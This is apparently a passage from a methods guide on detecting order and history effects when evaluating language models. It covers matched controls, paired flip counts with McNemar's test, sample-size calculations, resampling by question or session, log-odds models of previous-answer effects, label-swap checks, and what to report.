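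A run of Bs always ends in B, so a model that only copies the latest answer would appear to follow the whole run. Ending half the mixed histories in B separates these two explanations. If the model answers B as often after mixed histories that end in B as after the full run, the last answer is enough to cause the effect.

The evaluator can either write the answers to the earlier questions or let the model answer them. Writing them ensures that they are all correct, but models respond differently to text they didn't write. If the model answers them, it will sometimes get one wrong and disrupt the intended sequence, so these questions should be easy. The main result should include every session, because dropping those with wrong earlier answers would leave only sessions in which the model was doing well.

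He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, show how a matched control can separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of a longer conversation. When they repeatedly told Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again", its accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. The growing conversation could have caused this drop, but when they repeated the question nine times without the prompt, accuracy changed by only 0.2% to 2.8%, so the prompt was mostly responsible.

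### Analysing the answers

Each target appears in every condition, so the analysis should compare each target's results across conditions. A target *flips* if the model gets it right in one condition and wrong in the other. Targets with the same result in both conditions give no evidence about which condition is harder, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the flips. It checks whether they go one way more often than chance would explain.

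The number of items that flip in each direction is worth reporting alongside the difference in accuracy. If ten items go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 results changed.

Some flips are noise. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, two tries under the same conditions will give different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Running the isolated condition twice shows how many flips to expect by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

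#### How many questions?

The number of target questions depends on the change the evaluator wants to detect and on how many items flip. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest change that a study can reliably detect. Rearranged for the number of questions, it is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{share of items that flip}}{(\text{change to detect})^2}$$

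The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding an effect that exists. For a change of 5 points when 15% of items flip,

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 470$$

With 470 questions, about 70 answers would flip, roughly 47 from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right. The expected difference between these two counts is 2.8 standard errors. Because a result counts as significant above 1.96 standard errors, about 80% of such studies would find a significant difference.

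| Change to detect | 10% of items flip | 15% flip | 30% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 120 | 240 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 940 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 5,890 |

The 15% is close to the share of majority verdicts that changed in Temkit's experiment, but each of those verdicts combined ten answers. A test with one answer per condition will produce more flips, especially on questions chosen because the model's answers to them vary. If the model has an 80% chance of being right on each target, noise alone makes 32% of items flip, and the number of items needed rises to about 1,000.

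Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise, one from the model's varying answers to the same question and one from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, but this was the larger one in most of the tests Wang studied.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant when the analysis didn't pair the questions. Pairing reduced the required difference to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

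An ordinary sample-size calculator can give the wrong answer here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) works through an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% on the same questions, where the correct sample size was 1,028 questions. Three of five common formulas and tools gave a sample size for separate groups, which a tempting but incorrect adjustment for pairing turned into 515. The change is 5 points here too, but this example needs 1,028 questions rather than 470 because about a third of the items flip.

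A study that is too small can also exaggerate the effect it finds. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the true difference was 2 points and the test had 500 items. The study had a 25% chance of a significant result, and significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, that chance rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

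Testing several run lengths raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one can be as high as 14%. The evaluator can choose one length in advance as the main comparison, or use a stricter level for all three, which raises the required sample size from 470 to about 630.

#### Resampling whole questions

Ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so an evaluator can calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. The program draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. For each question it draws, it must include all the answers from every condition. It then recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

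Temkit's 8,387 scores came from only 63 items, and Temkit estimates that they were worth about 870 independent scores. For the forum comments, a test that treated the scores as independent gave a p-value below one in ten million for the shift, but resampling by item gave an interval for the shift that included zero.

When several scored items share a session, their answers can affect one another, so Li and Ding resample whole sessions instead.

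#### Log-odds and the previous answer

If the model's probabilities are available, the analysis can use them as well as whether each answer was right. For each target, the shift is the log-odds of the run's answer after the run minus its log-odds after the mixed history. The average shift over targets detects an effect too small to change the answer, so it should be reported beside the change in percentage points.

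If a language model never gives B in ten sampled answers, the estimated log-odds of B are minus infinity. The usual remedy is to use a statistical model that limits extreme estimates.

For a long session with many scored items, Li and Ding fit a model with the previous answer as a predictor:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \text{item} + \beta \times \text{previous answer} + \gamma \times \text{first in session} + \text{session}$$

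The previous answer is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The item term accounts for the fact that proposals differ in quality, and the session term for the fact that some sessions are more lenient throughout. The study of asylum judges used a similar equation, but it modeled the probability directly and had no term for each case.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, $\beta$ was −0.53, which multiplies the odds of a yes by 0.59. A proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have about a 58% chance after an acceptance. The raw gap of 6.4 points understates this effect because lenient sessions contain more acceptances, so acceptances tend to occur together.

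Answers before the most recent one can also affect the next answer, and the statistical model can include them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, each of the last three answers had a detectable effect. To check their models, Li and Ding collected 100 new sessions for each judge and compared how often a yes or no followed each earlier answer with what the models predicted. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

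Comparing two groups of items by their average acceptance rates can show a difference in quality where there is none. Suppose one group has two items whose log-odds of acceptance are 0 and 4, and the other has two items whose log-odds are both 2. The groups have the same average quality on this scale, but the judge accepts 74% of the first group and 88% of the second. In one simulation with equal average quality, the usual test's false positive rate rose from 18% with 30 sessions to 55% with 150.

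The 74% and 88% figures correctly give the share of each group that the judge will accept. They mislead only readers who take them as measures of average quality on the log-odds scale.

He and colleagues apply the same idea to right and wrong answers. If the chance that a right answer turns wrong on the next turn is $p$, and the chance that a wrong answer turns right is $q$, accuracy settles at

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

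wherever it started. With $p$ at 15% and $q$ at 5%, it settles at 25%, so a model that starts at 40% gets worse and one that starts at 10% gets better. This may explain why GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points on a very hard exam that it began with about 10% correct. An evaluator who saw only the rise might conclude that the model had reflected on its answers, when random switching could produce the same thing.

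### Traps, and how to spot them

**Near-certain answers.** If a model gives one answer with 99.9% probability, a real shift may be invisible, or a tiny change in wording may reverse the answer. Kang's rule for spotting saturated question pairs would catch such cases, and evaluators can apply a similar rule before interpreting a result. Evaluators without access to probabilities can repeat the question and check whether the answer ever varies. Ten identical answers are weak evidence that the model is nearly certain, however, because a model with a 74% chance of giving an answer will give it ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

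Harder questions or a finer answer scale can make order effects easier to detect. An evaluator who selects questions that respondents are unsure about should use a separate set of answers to choose them. Otherwise, some questions will be selected because of an unlucky first try, and their scores will change on the next try regardless of what came earlier in the session.

An evaluator can detect **label effects** by swapping the letters or the order of the options and checking whether the result changes. The remedy is to run both versions and look at each result before averaging. In a yes-or-no test, the evaluator can similarly reword the question so that "no" expresses the opinion that "yes" did before.

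Scoring software can produce an order effect by itself when it counts badly formatted answers as wrong. Accuracy below chance is a strong sign of this, as in Hankache's quiz. Another sign is that the share of unreadable replies differs between conditions. The software may also miss one answer more often than another. Temkit found that an early version of the scoring program missed some yes verdicts, and correcting it made the measured effect about a fifth larger.

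Unreadable replies should have their own category. If the conclusion holds under both of the extreme assumptions that Temkit tried for these replies, the missing answers don't matter.

#### When counterbalancing hides a bias

Averaging over orders can make a biased model look neutral. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas. They asked each model each dilemma 40 times, swapping the options in half of the tries. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because of the swap, it chose each option half the time, the same as a model with no preference would on average. Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93% of the time on that dilemma, whichever letter it had.

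When the options swap and the model's most common *letter* stays the same, that is a sign of this problem. This happened on 11 of the 18 dilemmas for Opus, all 18 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of this is chance, since a model that picked letters at random would show the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas. Sonnet's result was not clearly above that level.

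Won and colleagues advise reporting this share beside every average and not interpreting a neutral-looking average until the share is known to be low. They also suggest reporting results separately for the items on which the model does follow the content. Those items are a selected group, so their average can't replace the overall one.

The same averaging can hide order effects between questions. If a run pulls the model toward B on half the targets and pushes it equally far away on the other half, the mean effect is zero. Averaging over the four orders of a Williams square will also hide a large advantage for whichever block comes first. The results for each order and the spread of effects across questions show whether this has happened.

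### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell what an order effect is a difference *between*. For most evaluations, that means:

- whether the score describes questions in isolation or in a session, and what the system could carry over from earlier sessions
- the exact model, system prompt, reasoning setting and software used to reach the model
- the length and content of the histories, the answers in them, and who wrote those answers
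- how many orders the evaluator used, and how they were chosen
- accuracy, the share of answers that match the run, and the share of unreadable replies, for every condition
- flips in each direction, with the number expected from repeating the same condition
- an interval from resampling questions or sessions, and the smallest change the study could reliably detect
- the share of near-certain questions, and the results for each arrangement of the labels

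The software used to access the model mattered in Won and colleagues' study. Opus kept to one letter on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client, 39% through the ordinary developer interface, and 22% through that interface with reasoning on.

A study that finds no significant order effect may still have missed a substantial one. With 200 questions, 15% of which flip between right and wrong when the order changes, a study can reliably detect only changes in accuracy of about 8 percentage points or more. A stronger approach is to decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, say 2 points in either direction, and to claim that there is no important effect only if the whole confidence interval lies within those limits.

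Publishing the individual replies, each with the history that came before it, takes little work and lets other people check the result. Temkit's repository includes both.
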